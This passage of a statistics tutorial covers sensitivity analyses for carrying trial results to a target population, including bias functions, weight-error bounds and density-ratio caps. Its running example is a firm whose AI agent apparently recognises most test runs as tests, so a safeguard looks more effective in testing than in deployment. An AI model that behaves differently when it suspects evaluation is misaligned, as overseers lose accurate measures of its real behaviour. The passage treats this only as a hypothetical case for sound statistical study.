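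Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2021), in *Causal effect on a target population*, avoid this problem by assuming that a wholly unmeasured modifier is independent of the measured covariates, which makes the plain and adjusted differences equal. They call the assumption strong. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity analysis when Generalizing Causal Effects from Multiple Studies*, note that later methods, including Huang's analysis of errors in the weights, do not require it.

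### Filling in the modifier or using a proxy

Colnet and colleagues also consider an effect modifier that is measured in the target population but not in the trial. They assume that the effect is linear in the covariates and that the covariates are normally distributed with the same variances and correlations in both populations. The imbalance to use is then the difference in means minus the part that the measured covariates predict. For the firm, this is 60 minus 10, or 50 points.

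Filling in the missing values from task length does not reduce the error. If the firm learned from trial runs that the agent suspects a test in 85% of short tasks and 60% of long ones, and applied those rates to deployment, it would conclude that the agent takes 0.4 × 85% + 0.6 × 60% = 70% of deployment runs for tests. The formula −0.02 − 0.20 × 0.70 then gives −0.16, the estimate the firm started with. The filled-in values depend only on task length, which the firm has already adjusted for, so they add no information. Colnet and colleagues prove that linear imputation leaves the same error as dropping the modifier, whichever dataset lacks it.

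A *proxy*, a variable recorded in both settings that tracks the missing one imperfectly, does help. If the proxy equals the modifier plus unrelated noise, the share of the error that remains is

noise variance ÷ (modifier variance + noise variance).

Suppose suspicion is a matter of degree and the firm scores how artificial each environment looks. If the noise in the score has a quarter of the variance of suspicion, adjusting for the score leaves a fifth of the error, so an error of 0.10 shrinks to 0.02. If the noise has the same variance as suspicion, half the error remains. The noise must also average zero in both settings. If customers' systems are scored as more artificial than the agent finds them, this condition fails and adjusting could increase the error.

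Colnet and colleagues tested their formulas on data from a Tennessee class-size experiment, where the true effect was known. Among 4,218 children, small classes raised grades by 12.80 points. They then created a skewed trial by selecting 563 children according to the type of neighborhood their school was in, and the effect in that trial was 4.85 points. Adjusting for all covariates brought the estimate to 13.05, but adjusting for all except neighborhood gave 5.87. When they treated neighborhood as missing only from the target data and assumed a range for its mean that included the true value, the estimated effect ranged from 9.5 to 16.7. When they treated it as missing from the trial, the formula predicted an error of −6.4, and the actual error was −7.08.

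That second prediction used the true imbalance, which an analyst would not know. It also used a strength that Colnet and colleagues estimated after imputing neighborhood in the trial. They proved that a linear imputation contains no information beyond the other covariates, so a regression that includes all of those covariates could not separate the contribution of imputed neighborhood from theirs.

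In their medical application, Colnet and colleagues carry the results of the CRASH-3 trial of tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, over to French patients with head injuries. The outcome is a disability score on which lower is better. The transported estimate is −0.08, with a confidence interval from −0.50 to 0.44. The missing modifier is the time from injury to treatment, and they suggest that if French patients get the drug 20 minutes sooner, the benefit there could be statistically significant. For that, omitting time to treatment would have to have shifted the estimate by more than 0.44. They cite earlier work in which each 20 minutes of delay made the drug 10% less effective, but the trial's effect on this score was −0.29, and 10% of that is only 0.03. Unless delay matters far more for disability than that figure implies, accounting for time to treatment would not make the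 result significant.

### Strength and imbalance as shares of variance

The units of U can be a nuisance when U is something vague, such as motivation. Asiaee and colleagues therefore replace strength and imbalance with two proportions, each between 0 and 1. One, R²(effect), is the share of the variation in individual effects that U explains after adjustment for X. The other, R²(trial), is the share of the variation in trial membership that U explains after the same adjustment. The size of the error is then at most

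σ × √( R²(effect) × R²(trial) ÷ V ),

where σ is the standard deviation of individual effects after adjustment for X, and V is the variance of trial membership that X leaves unexplained when the analyst pools trial and target records.

The formula requires that the missing modifier change the effect linearly, with the same strength at every x, and that its imbalance also be the same at every x. If the firm pools its 2,000 test runs with 2,000 deployment tasks, V is 0.208. If σ is 0.51, a modifier with the suspected values in the table would explain about 3% of the variation in effects and 26% of the variation in trial membership, and the formula gives the same error of 0.10 as before.

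The *robustness value* is the smallest product of the two proportions that could cause an error of size B, and it equals V × (B/σ)². For the firm, with B = 0.16, it is about 0.020. A modifier that explained 14% of each kind of variation would be just enough to bring the effect to zero.

This depends on σ, which no trial can reveal because nobody sees both potential outcomes of the same unit. Asiaee and colleagues suggest capping it at the square root of the summed variances of the outcome in the two arms, which is where the firm's 0.51 comes from. But the variance of a difference is

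Var[Y(1)] + Var[Y(0)] − 2 × Cov[Y(1), Y(0)],

so the cap is valid only if the two potential outcomes are not negatively correlated. They are if the safeguard prevents 40 failures per hundred long runs and causes 20, which the trial cannot rule out. The standard deviation of individual effects would then be 0.75, above the suggested cap of 0.63. The sum of the two standard deviations, here 0.89, is a valid cap whatever the correlation. Using it across both task lengths raises the firm's σ to 0.72 and halves the robustness value to 0.010. Both caps come from trial outcomes, whereas σ refers to trial and target together, so either one also assumes that outcomes vary no more in the target.

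Robustness values are easy to misread because the error grows with the square root of the product. In an example from Asiaee and colleagues, the robustness value is 0.04 and the product for age, the strongest measured modifier, is 0.02. They say that a missing modifier would have to be twice as strong as age to reverse the sign of the effect. On the scale of the effect, however, a missing modifier with the same product as age would already produce 71% of the error needed to reverse the sign.

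The robustness value also depends on how many target records the analyst pools. With 198,000 deployment tasks instead of 2,000, the firm's value would fall from 0.020 to about 0.0008, even though neither the safeguard nor deployment had changed. R²(trial) also shrinks, so comparisons within one dataset still work, but comparing robustness values between studies tells us little.

The assumption of constant strength matters too. In the paper's simulation where strength varied with a covariate, the bounds contained the true effect more often as the cap on strength rose, but less than 95% of the time even at the highest cap tried. According to the paper's abstract, however, simulations show that the bounds remain conservative when the model is wrong. If the modifier is strongest among the units where it is also most imbalanced, the average product of strength and imbalance exceeds the product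 of their averages. Capping strength and imbalance separately at every x, as in the firm's interval from −0.26 to −0.06, avoids this problem if the caps hold for every kind of unit.

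## Allowing for error in the weights

To limit strength and imbalance, an analyst must first name the missing modifier and choose a scale for it. *Sensitivity Analysis in the Generalization of Experimental Results* (Huang, 2022) starts from the weights instead. If a modifier is missing, the analyst has given some trial units too much weight and others too little. The error in the transported estimate depends on the size of these mistakes and how strongly they correlate with the treatment effect. The missing modifier U can have any distribution and change the effect in any way, and it can represent several modifiers at once.

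### From the weights to the error

The firm's weight for each kind of run, w, is that kind's share of deployment divided by its share of the trial. The *ideal weight*, w*, is the same ratio when both X and U define the kinds. For example, long tasks that the agent does not take for tests make up 54% of deployment and 8% of the trial, so their ideal weight is 6.75, but the firm gave them a weight of 3. The table uses the invented figures for the agent's suspicions, with a strength of −0.20.

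| Kind of run | Share of trial | Weight used | Ideal weight | Error (ε) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, taken for a test | 68% | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.29 | −0.13 |
| Short, not taken for a test | 12% | 0.5 | 2.17 | −1.67 | 0.07 |
| Long, taken for a test | 12% | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −0.28 |
| Long, not taken for a test | 8% | 3 | 6.75 | −3.75 | −0.08 |

Write τ for the effect on a single unit. If the transport assumption holds given X and U together, the average of w* × τ over the trial is the target effect. The transported estimate is the average of w × τ, so

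transported estimate − target effect = average of ε × τ, where ε = w − w*.

Multiplying share, error and effect in each row and adding the products gives −0.026 − 0.014 − 0.084 + 0.024 = −0.10. This is the firm's estimate of −0.16 minus the effect of −0.06 in deployment, and it equals strength times imbalance.

Both sets of weights average 1, so ε averages zero, and the average of ε × τ is the covariance of the two. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations. With ρ for the correlation between ε and τ, and σ² for the variance of individual effects in the trial (now without any adjustment for X), the error is

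ρ × √( Var(ε) × σ² ).

Huang then rewrites Var(ε). Among units with the same X, the ideal weights average out to the weight used. For long tasks, 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 6.75 = 3. It follows that ε is uncorrelated with w, and that the variances add up: Var(w*) = Var(w) + Var(ε). If R² is the share of the variance in the ideal weights that is due to the error, Var(ε) equals Var(w) × R² ÷ (1 − R²), and the formula becomes

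error = ρ × √( Var(w) × R² ÷ (1 − R²) × σ² ).

The firm's weights have a variance of 0.8 × 0.5² + 0.2 × 3² − 1 = 1.0, and the ideal weights have a variance of 3.27. R² is therefore 2.27 ÷ 3.27, or 0.69.

The 2022 preprint and the journal version, *Sensitivity analysis for the generalization of experimental results* (Huang, 2024), use the same formula. The preprint presents R², ρ and σ² as sensitivity parameters. The journal version keeps only R² and ρ as sensitivity parameters and treats Var(w) × σ² as a scaling factor, which the analyst estimates or sets an upper limit on using the trial data.

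### Limits on each part

R² lies between 0 and 1 because the two variances add up to the total. The correlation ρ lies between −1 and 1, and the trial data narrow this range slightly. Since w and ε are uncorrelated, the error cannot account for any variation in effects that w accounts for, so ρ² is at most 1 minus the squared correlation between w and τ. The covariance of w and τ is the change that weighting made to the estimate, which is −0.04 for the firm. The limit on ρ is tightest when σ² is smallest, and even then ρ can be anywhere between −0.992 and 0.992, so the limit makes almost no practical difference here.

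No trial reveals σ² itself, but the outcome distributions in the two arms limit it. Effects vary most if the units with the highest outcomes under treatment would have had the lowest without it, and least if the two rankings agree. Let Q₁(u) and Q₀(u) be the outcomes at quantile u with and without the treatment. Then σ² is at least

∫ [Q₁(u) − Q₀(u)]² du − (average effect)²

and at most

∫ [Q₁(u) − Q₀(1 − u)]² du − (average effect)²,

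with both integrals running from 0 to 1. For a yes-or-no outcome, each integral is the share of units whose outcome the treatment changes. The firm's safeguard changes the outcome of at least 12% of runs, if it prevents 12 failures per hundred and causes none. It changes at most 28%, if it prevents all 20 of the failures that would occur without it and causes all 8 that occur with it. Subtracting 0.12² gives a σ² between 0.106 and 0.266.

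The preprint and Huang's dissertation, Huang (2023), *Towards Credible Causal Inference under Real-World Complications*, both print these limits incorrectly. They omit the squares in the integrals and do not subtract the squared average effect. Each limit then reduces to the average effect, which is −0.12 for the firm, but a variance cannot be negative.

All three parts are bounded, but the error is not, because R² ÷ (1 − R²) grows without limit as R² approaches 1. Suppose the agent had taken 96% of the long trial runs for tests instead of 60%. The ideal weight on the few remaining long runs would be 67.5, and R² would be 0.97. If the agent had recognized every long test, no weights could correct the estimate, because the trial would contain no long runs of the kind that dominates deployment. Huang assumes overlap on the missing modifier as well as on the measured covariates, which is a strong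 assumption for an agent that is good at spotting tests.

The preprint also proposes an "extreme scenario", which sets both ρ² and R² to 1 minus the squared correlation between w and τ. Huang calls the resulting error an upper bound, but it is not one, because a larger R² is possible with the same ρ and gives a larger error.

### The robustness value and the contour plot

Huang's *robustness value* is the value that ρ² and R² must both take for the error to equal the whole estimate. Setting them equal in the error formula and solving gives

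robustness value = ½ × ( √(a² + 4a) − a ), where a = estimate² ÷ (Var(w) × σ²).

For the firm, with σ² at its maximum of 0.266, a is 0.096 and the robustness value is about 0.27. The effect in deployment would be zero if the error in the weights explained 27% of the variation in the ideal weights and 27% of the variation in individual effects. If the firm assumes that the safeguard never causes a failure, σ² is 0.106 and the robustness value rises to about 0.39. The suspicion figures in the table are inconsistent with that assumption because one row has an effect of +0.07.

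The value of 0.27 describes only one combination of R² and ρ that removes the effect. Huang recommends also drawing a contour plot, with R² on the horizontal axis, ρ on the vertical axis and lines joining points of equal error. The analyst shades the region in which the error is large enough to overturn the conclusion. Huang calls a modifier in this region a "killer confounder". For the firm, the boundary of the region runs through these points:

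| R² | Size of ρ that brings the effect to zero, σ² = 0.266 | Size of ρ that brings the effect to zero, σ² = 0.106 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.93 | impossible |
| 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

The modifier the agent suspects has an R² of 0.69 and, with σ² at 0.266, a ρ of −0.13. At that R², a ρ of −0.21 would be enough to bring the effect to zero, although it would explain only about 4% of the variation in effects. Someone who took the robustness value as a minimum for both R² and the share of variation explained would wrongly dismiss such a modifier.

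The robustness value from the partial R² bound of Asiaee and colleagues falls as the analyst pools more target records. Huang's does not, because it uses only variances within the trial. But Huang's does depend on how much the weights vary, so a trial that resembles its target on the measured covariates will have a high robustness value, and look safe, even if it differs greatly on the missing one. Suppose 45% of the firm's trial runs had been short tasks, close to deployment's 40%. The variance of the weights would be only 0.01, and the robustness value would be 0.88 instead of 0.27. The agent's suspicion would still cause an error of 0.10, and it would now account for 99% of the variance in the ideal weights. At that R², a correlation of about −0.22 would bring the effect to zero, which is almost the same correlation as before.

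An older family of methods, *marginal sensitivity models*, caps the ratio between each weight and its ideal value. In the firm's table the cap would have to be at least 6 because of the long tasks that the agent believes are tests, which make up only 12% of the trial. Huang objects that a cap on the worst ratio can be very conservative when weights are extreme, as they often are in this setting. R² averages over all the errors, so badly weighted units matter less if they are rare. But R² is of little use here without a second parameter, ρ. At an R² of 0.69 and the largest possible ρ, the formula allows an error of 0.77 in either direction.

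### Benchmarks from measured covariates

To judge which values of R² and ρ are plausible, Huang suggests dropping each measured covariate in turn and computing the weights again. Let r be the variance of the resulting change in the weights, divided by Var(w). A missing modifier whose error has k times this variance then has

R² = k × r ÷ (1 + k × r).

The denominator accounts for the increase in the variance of the ideal weights that including another modifier would cause. The analyst can also multiply the covariate's correlation with the effects by a chosen factor, or drop several covariates together to represent a stronger modifier.

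When the missing modifier is exactly as strong as the covariate, the benchmark error is the change in the estimate when the analyst drops that covariate. For the firm, dropping task length moves the estimate from −0.16 back to −0.12, so the benchmark error is 0.04 (with R² = 0.5 and ρ = 0.08).

Huang divides the estimate by the benchmark error to get the *minimum relative confounding strength*. The firm's is −4, so an error would have to be four times as large as the one from omitting task length, and in the opposite direction, to bring the effect to zero. The invented suspicion figures produce an error two and a half times as large as the benchmark. The comparison is useful only if the measured covariates are a fair guide to the missing ones, and the firm measured only one.

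### Job training in Omaha

Huang tests the method on the National JTPA Study, a set of job training experiments at 16 US sites from 1987 to 1989. The study randomly gave two thirds of eligible applicants access to the program and recorded earnings in a survey 18 months later. Huang takes the adult women at one site as the trial and those at the other 15 sites as the target. Because the women in the target were also randomized, Huang can compare the transported estimate with an experimental estimate of the effect there.

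The main example in the preprint is Omaha, Nebraska, which had 636 women, compared with 5,466 at the other sites. About half of the Omaha women were Black, compared with 24% elsewhere, and 10% were married, compared with 21%. Huang chose weights that equalized the averages of eight covariates, which were earlier earnings, age, hourly wage, years of education, high-school completion, marriage, and indicators for Black and Hispanic women. The program raised earnings by $1,110 in Omaha, and the transported estimate is $1,360.

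With σ² capped at 8.4 (in squared thousands of dollars), the robustness value is 0.41. On the contour plot, an R² of 0.25 requires a correlation of 0.93 to bring the effect to zero, and an R² of 0.75 requires 0.31. Three covariates gave the largest benchmark errors:

| Covariate | R² | ρ | Benchmark error | Estimate ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.20 | −0.49 | −$630 | −2.2 |
| Age | 0.06 | 0.75 | $480 | 2.8 |
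| Earlier earnings | 0.04 | 0.59 | $310 | 4.4 |

The negative sign for race means that leaving it out makes the estimate too low. If a missing modifier were similar to race, the true effect would therefore be above $1,360. Only a modifier whose omission made the estimate too high could threaten the conclusion. None of the other five covariates gave an error above $250 in either direction. Huang concludes that the estimate is quite robust. The actual effect at the other sites was $1,250, which is $110 below the estimate.

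The robustness value of 0.41 depends on the cap of 8.4, which is the variance of earnings in the treated group minus the variance in the control group, rather than the maximum from the two outcome distributions. This cap is valid only under the assumption that the program's effect does not tend to be smaller for women who would have earned more without it. Huang supports this assumption by citing the original study, which found larger effects among women with higher past wages or household incomes. But a program that mainly helps women who would otherwise have had no job would violate it. If σ² were four times as large, the robustness value would be 0.23. The assumption cannot hold for the firm, because its outcomes vary less with the safeguard than without it.

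The close match with the actual effect is also weaker evidence than it looks. In the dissertation, the Omaha estimate and its standard error are both $1,370. Sampling error alone could easily have moved the estimate by more than $1,000, so it was partly luck that it fell within $110 of the actual effect. The unadjusted Omaha effect was only $140 from the actual effect.

Huang also extends the method to doubly robust estimators. The formula has the same form but replaces each unit's whole effect with the part that the outcome model fails to predict. In Omaha this lowers the variance cap from 8.4 to 6.79 and raises the robustness value to 0.44. The firm would gain almost nothing from the extension, because task length explains less than 1% of the largest possible variance in effects.

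Readers can repeat the Omaha analysis in the programming language R with senseweight's *external validity* guide, which comes with the package and the data.

### Sites where the estimate was further off

The preprint's appendix reports a more sensitive case, Corpus Christi in Texas, with 524 women. Hispanic women made up 69% of the trial there and 7% of the target population. The effect within the site was −$210, and weighting raised it to $730. The robustness value was 0.14, and leaving out either race or high-school completion gave a benchmark error of $480, about two thirds of the weighted estimate. The actual effect elsewhere was $1,370.

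Huang interprets the larger error as consistent with the lower robustness value. But the robustness value concerns errors whose correction would bring the estimate down to zero, and this estimate was too low. Correcting for a missing modifier that made the program look less effective than it was would not have threatened the conclusion that the program helped.

Huang's dissertation gives results for all 16 sites, and they do not support using the robustness value to predict accuracy. Estimates from the eight sites with the highest robustness values missed the actual effect by a median of about $1,700, compared with about $900 for the other eight. One site with 38 women had an estimate of −$11,880 and a robustness value of 0.52, although the actual effect elsewhere was $1,270. The robustness value rises with the size of the estimate, so a badly wrong estimate can seem robust because it is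 large. Sampling error explains part of these misses, especially at the small sites. The caps on σ² also look unreliable. They range from 5 to 391, which would mean that the standard deviation of the program's effects was almost nine times as large at one site as at another.

The main example in the journal version is Coosa Valley, Georgia, with 788 women. Weighting raised the estimate from $1,630 to $2,810, further from the actual effect of $1,180. The robustness value was 0.56, and no measured covariate gave a benchmark error above $260. The weighted estimate was off by $1,630, more than six times the largest benchmark, but the standard error was $1,210, so this could be chance.

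The journal version adds a second robustness value, for the error at which an effect stops being statistically significant. In Coosa Valley this was only 0.08, and the effect would have lost significance if a missing modifier had 1.1 times the benchmark error for Hispanic ethnicity. Huang sets no cutoff for either value and warns that neither can rule out a modifier strong enough to overturn the result.

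## Allowing outcomes to differ between trial and target

An analyst may suspect that the target setting differs from the trial without knowing which variable is responsible. Several methods therefore set a limit on how much outcomes, or the unmeasured traits that drive them, could differ between trial and target units with the same measured covariates.

### Stating the gap in average outcomes

Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions for studies extending inferences*, describe the gap in each arm with a *bias function*:

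u(a, x) = E[Y(a) | X = x, S = 1] − E[Y(a) | X = x, S = 0].

This is the trial average minus the target average among units with covariates x. To correct the transported outcome under treatment a, the analyst subtracts the average of u(a, X) over the target's covariates. The difference between the two bias functions, δ(x) = u(1, x) − u(0, x), is the trial effect minus the target effect at x. So

target effect = transported estimate − average of δ(X) in the target.

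Bounded variation caps the same gap at λ. With bias functions, the analyst instead chooses values for the gap and calculates the effect each implies. If the firm sets δ to −0.10 for both task lengths, the effect in deployment is −0.16 + 0.10 = −0.06, the same figure as the one from the agent's suspicions.

Dahabreh and colleagues suggest trying pairs of values for u(0) and δ, since people can often reason about both. For example, if trial participants are healthier than other patients, they would probably do better even without treatment, which determines the sign of u(0). If they joined because they expected to benefit more than most, that determines the sign of δ. The corrected estimators remain doubly robust as long as the bias functions are correct.

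They try this on two centers from a trial of peginterferon, a drug for chronic hepatitis C that lowers platelet counts. One center, with 94 patients, serves as the trial, and the other, with 92, serves as the target. They picked this pair because the unadjusted effects differed widely, at −24.9 and −84.9 thousand platelets. The transported estimate is −49.7 (95% confidence interval −67.4 to −32.0), compared with −62.1 in the target center after adjustment for chance differences between its arms. The value of δ that would have made the two estimates match is therefore about 12.

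The analysis varies u(0) over three values and δ over seven, from −60 to 60. The 21 combinations give only seven different treatment effects, because u(0) cancels when the effect is a difference in average outcomes. The value of u(0) still affects the average outcomes themselves and their ratios.

Dahabreh and colleagues write that the effect changes sign once δ falls below −25 or −30. Their formula gives an effect of −49.7 − δ, which stays negative until δ falls below −49.7, so the result is more robust than they say. The figures they quote are close to the δ at which the confidence interval first includes zero (about −32).

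Bias functions work less well when outcomes have a minimum or a maximum. Suppose the firm sets u(1) to 0.10, meaning that the safeguard performs better in deployment than in testing. The average failure rate with the safeguard then falls from 14% to 4%, but the rate on short tasks falls from 5% to −5%, which is impossible. The firm could let u depend on task length, but with many covariates it could easily miss an impossible value. Dahabreh and colleagues recommend the method mainly for outcomes without such limits.

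### Tilting the outcome distribution

Their later method avoids impossible values by changing the whole distribution of outcomes instead of its average. Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues (2022), in *Global sensitivity analysis for studies extending inferences from a randomized trial*, assume that the target distribution in arm a is proportional to

e^(η × q(y)) × the trial distribution,

at each value of the covariates. Here q is an increasing function that the analyst picks, often just q(y) = y, and η is the sensitivity parameter, with one value per arm. A positive η makes high outcomes more common in the target, a negative η makes them rarer, and η = 0 restores the transport assumption.

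For a yes-or-no outcome, the tilt multiplies the odds by e^η. If the trial failure rate is p, the target rate is

e^η × p ÷ (e^η × p + 1 − p),

which always lies between 0 and 1. There is also a way to read η as selection. Among units with the same covariates, e^η is the odds ratio for being outside the trial, comparing those that would fail under the given treatment with those that would not.

Two parameters are awkward to display, so Dahabreh and colleagues set η in the untreated arm to minus its value in the treated arm. A positive η then makes outcomes in the target worse with the treatment and better without it. For the firm this gives:

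| η | Failure rate without safeguard | Failure rate with safeguard | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 14% | −0.16 |
| 0.25 | 25% | 17% | −0.08 |
| 0.5 | 21.1% | 20.7% | −0.004 |
| 1 | 14% | 29% | 0.15 |

The effect reaches zero when η is about 0.51. At that value, the odds of failure in the target population are about 1.67 times the trial odds with the safeguard and about 0.60 times the trial odds without it.

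Dahabreh and colleagues apply the method to the trial of coronary surgery, using the 733 randomized patients and 955 decliners with complete records. They vary η from 0 to 1 and describe this as covering fairly strong selection, but the upper end is stronger than that suggests. If we ignore the covariates, an η of 1 changes the trial's ten-year mortality from 17.4% to 36% with surgery and from 20.4% to 9% without it. An η of just 0.1 makes the two equal. Positive values of η all make surgery worse for decliners than for the randomized patients, so an analyst who wanted to know how much better it might be for decliners would also need negative values.

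As expected, the results were more sensitive to η for the decliners alone than for the whole cohort, because the cohort includes randomized patients whose outcomes do not depend on it.

Using a single η per arm also restricts how the difference between trial and target can vary across tasks. Suppose the agent's suspicion matters only when the safeguard is on. With the invented figures used earlier, failures with the safeguard would rise in deployment from 5% to 15% on short tasks and from 20% to 30% on long ones. No single η reproduces both increases, because short tasks require 1.21 and long ones 0.54, but a constant bias function of −0.10 does. Neither form is more natural in general, and an analyst who relies on either one is making an assumption about how the gap varies across tasks as well as limiting its size.

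### Capping the density ratio of the missing modifier

Bounds avoid having to choose a shape, because they cover every difference up to a stated size. Nie, Imbens and Wager (2021), in *Covariate Balancing Sensitivity Analysis for Extrapolating Randomized Trials across Locations*, let U stand for all unmeasured effect modifiers together and assume that

1/Γ ≤ (density of U in the target) ÷ (density of U in the trial) ≤ Γ

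among units with the same measured covariates. With Γ = 2, every type of unit is at most twice as common in the target as in the trial, and at least half as common. This is a marginal sensitivity model, the kind that caps the ratio between each weight and its ideal value.

The analyst does not have to say what U is. The method multiplies each trial unit's ordinary weight by an unknown number between 1/Γ and Γ. A computer searches for the multipliers that give the largest estimated effect, then for those that give the smallest. Since the estimate is linear in the multipliers, both searches are linear programs, which standard software solves quickly.

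This first version gives needlessly wide bounds. It doesn't require the multipliers to average 1, so at Γ = 4 the firm's failure rate without the safeguard could be 4 × 30% = 120%. It also doesn't use the firm's knowledge that 60% of deployment tasks are long.

Nie and colleagues therefore add *covariate balance*, which requires that, after multiplication, the averages of the measured covariates in each arm of the trial still equal those in the target. This rules out multipliers that would turn 60% long tasks into 70%. Balance on a constant term also forces the multipliers to average 1. The analyst can also require balance on squares and products of covariates, and each added condition narrows the interval or leaves it unchanged.

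Γ, like the cap on the firm's weights, has to be at least 6 to cover the agent's suspicions. The balanced bounds on the effect are then −0.86 and 0.59, which are of little use.

Nie and colleagues test their bounds on GAIN, a California welfare-to-work program whose evaluators randomized recipients separately in several counties. They carry the result from Los Angeles to Riverside and vice versa, with average quarterly income over nine years as the outcome. Because both counties ran experiments, they can compare the bounds with the experimental estimate in the target county. Balance makes the bounds clearly narrower, and the bounds contain that estimate as Γ increases. The researchers compute confidence intervals from 1,000 bootstrap samples.

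Riverside and Los Angeles make a demanding test because their participants differed greatly. *Evaluating the Differential Effects of Alternative Welfare-to-Work Training Components* (Hotz, Imbens and Klerman, 2006) reports that over the first three years the program raised earnings by 63% in Riverside and by 23% in the three other large counties, including Los Angeles. Over 95% of participants in Los Angeles had been on welfare a year before randomization, compared with fewer than 65% in Riverside, because Los Angeles began with people who had received welfare for three consecutive years.

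The programs also differed. Riverside pushed people to take a job quickly, while Los Angeles emphasized education and training much more. Nie and colleagues assume that people with the same X and U would have the same outcomes in either county, which is doubtful if "treatment" means job search in one and classes in the other. A Γ large enough to cover the Riverside estimate may reflect differences between the programs as well as between the people.

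But the long follow-up may have made the test easier to pass. *The Long-Term Gains from GAIN*, by Hotz, Imbens and Klerman, reports that the early advantage of the programs that put work first disappears in later years.

### Capping the ratio of outcome densities

A different version of the treatment changes outcomes without any change in the units. So does interference, where one unit's outcome depends on how many others get the treatment. In their paper on outcome shift, Asiaee and colleagues handle these cases together with missing modifiers by putting the cap on the outcomes themselves. Write f for the density of the outcome, or its probability if it takes only a few values. For each arm a and each x, the ratio

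r(y) = f(y | a, x, target) ÷ f(y | a, x, trial)

must lie between 1/Λ and Λ for every outcome y. It must also average 1 over the trial outcomes in that arm at that x, so that the target probabilities add up to 1. Setting Λ = 1 gives the transport assumption.

Any Γ that is large enough for the modifiers is also large enough for the outcomes, because the outcome distribution at x is an average over the values of U, and an average cannot change by a larger factor than its weights do. It often changes by much less. If suspicion matters only when the safeguard is on, the largest ratio of failure rates is 15% ÷ 5% = 3, while the ratio for the agent's beliefs is 6. The bounds at Λ = 3 run from −0.61 to 0.32.

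### Why the worst case is a threshold

The average outcome is as high as the cap allows when every outcome above some threshold has the ratio Λ and every outcome below it has the ratio 1/Λ. Only outcomes exactly at the threshold can have a ratio in between. If a permitted r did not have this form, some outcome would have a ratio above 1/Λ while a higher outcome had a ratio below Λ. Moving a little probability from the lower outcome to the higher one would then raise the average without changing the total probability, so r could not give the maximum.

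The condition that r averages 1 fixes the threshold. If a share s of the trial outcomes lies above it,

s × Λ + (1 − s) ÷ Λ = 1, which gives s = 1 ÷ (Λ + 1).

At Λ = 2, the highest possible average comes from counting the top third of outcomes double and the rest half. The lowest comes from counting the bottom third double instead. Each bound on the effect combines the highest average in one arm with the lowest in the other.

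For a yes-or-no outcome with trial rate p, the highest and lowest target rates are

highest: the smaller of Λp and 1 − (1 − p)/Λ
lowest: the larger of p/Λ and 1 − Λ(1 − p).

Each line has a second expression because Λ also limits how much the success rate can change. Long tasks without the safeguard fail 40% of the time, and doubling this at Λ = 2 would give 80%. But the success rate can at most halve, from 60% to 30%, so the highest possible failure rate is 70%.

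| Failure rate | Trial | Λ = 1.2 | Λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, without safeguard | 15% | 12.5% to 18% | 7.5% to 30% |
| Long, without safeguard | 40% | 33.3% to 48% | 20% to 70% |
| Short, with safeguard | 5% | 4.2% to 6% | 2.5% to 10% |
| Long, with safeguard | 20% | 16.7% to 24% | 10% to 40% |
| Deployment mix, without | 30% | 25% to 36% | 15% to 54% |
| Deployment mix, with | 14% | 11.7% to 16.8% | 7% to 28% |

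At Λ = 1.2, the effect is between 11.7% − 36% and 16.8% − 25%, or [−0.243, −0.082], so the safeguard helps. At Λ = 2, the effect is between 7% − 54% and 28% − 15%, or [−0.47, 0.13], so the safeguard could do harm. The balanced bounds of Nie and colleagues give the same intervals with Γ in place of Λ, because the firm has only one yes-or-no covariate.

### The tipping point

Asiaee and colleagues define the tipping point as the smallest Λ at which the interval includes zero. For the firm, the upper limit of the effect is 0.14 × Λ − 0.30 ÷ Λ. Setting this to zero gives

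Λ² = 0.30 ÷ 0.14, so Λ = √2.143 = 1.46.

At this value the failure rate could be 20.5% both with and without the safeguard.

The square root of the ratio of the two failure rates gives the correct tipping point only if failures are rare enough that the cap on successes does not matter. In every group of units, the failure rate must be at most 1 ÷ (Λ + 1) in the safer arm and at most Λ ÷ (Λ + 1) in the riskier arm. At Λ = 1.46 these limits are 41% and 59%, and the firm's highest rates, 20% and 40%, are below them. If a treatment lowered failures from 90% to 80%, this formula would give √(0.9/0.8) = 1.06, but the correct tipping point, calculated from the success rates, is √(0.2/0.1) = 1.41.

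If the cap holds, the sign of the effect is certain when Λ is below the tipping point and undetermined when Λ is above it. When suspicion matters only with the safeguard on, for example, Λ has to be 3, twice the tipping point, yet the effect in deployment is still −0.06. The shift in this case is large on short tasks and much smaller on long ones, whereas the worst case uses the full cap everywhere and pushes the two arms in opposite directions.

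If the firm knows that the deployment failure rate without the safeguard is 25%, only the other arm is uncertain, and the tipping point rises to 0.25 ÷ 0.14 = 1.79. The firm also could not defend a cap below 1.2 for the arm without the safeguard, because the predicted rate of 30% would be 1.2 times the actual rate.

A cap on a ratio works poorly for rare events. If no short run with the safeguard had failed in the trial, the bounds would put the failure rate for such runs in deployment at zero, however large Λ is, since any multiple of zero is zero. That conclusion would be unsafe with only 400 short runs in each arm, because a failure that happens once in a thousand runs would probably not have shown up. The model also rules out any kind of outcome that is possible only in the target.

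If each arm's average can shift by at most λ, the bounds on the average effect are −0.16 ± 2λ, whatever the rest of the distribution does. Asiaee and colleagues argue that a cap on the shift in averages cannot replace a cap on the density ratio, because it leaves the rest of the distribution free and can make worst-case bounds uninformative. This objection is fair if the analyst cares about the tails, but it matters little for an average effect. A cap on the density ratio has other advantages, since it never produces a negative failure rate and lets a rate of 40% move by more points than a rate of 5%, which is often more believable than the same shift for both.

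Λ is hard to interpret when outcomes are continuous, because the cap must hold even at the extremes. If outcomes follow a bell curve and stay within three standard deviations of the mean, a formula in the paper shows that moving the curve by a quarter of a standard deviation requires a Λ of about 2. The worst case allowed by Λ = 2 moves the average by about 0.55 standard deviations, more than twice as far.

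### The sorting algorithm

The threshold makes the bounds easy to compute without a linear program. For the highest average in one arm, the published algorithm works as follows:

1. Rescale the transport weights so that they add up to 1 over the arm.
2. Sort the units by outcome and give each one its weight divided by Λ. These reduced weights add up to 1/Λ, which leaves 1 − 1/Λ to hand out.
3. Starting from the highest outcome, raise each unit to Λ times its original weight until nothing is left.
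4. Add up the outcomes times their new weights.

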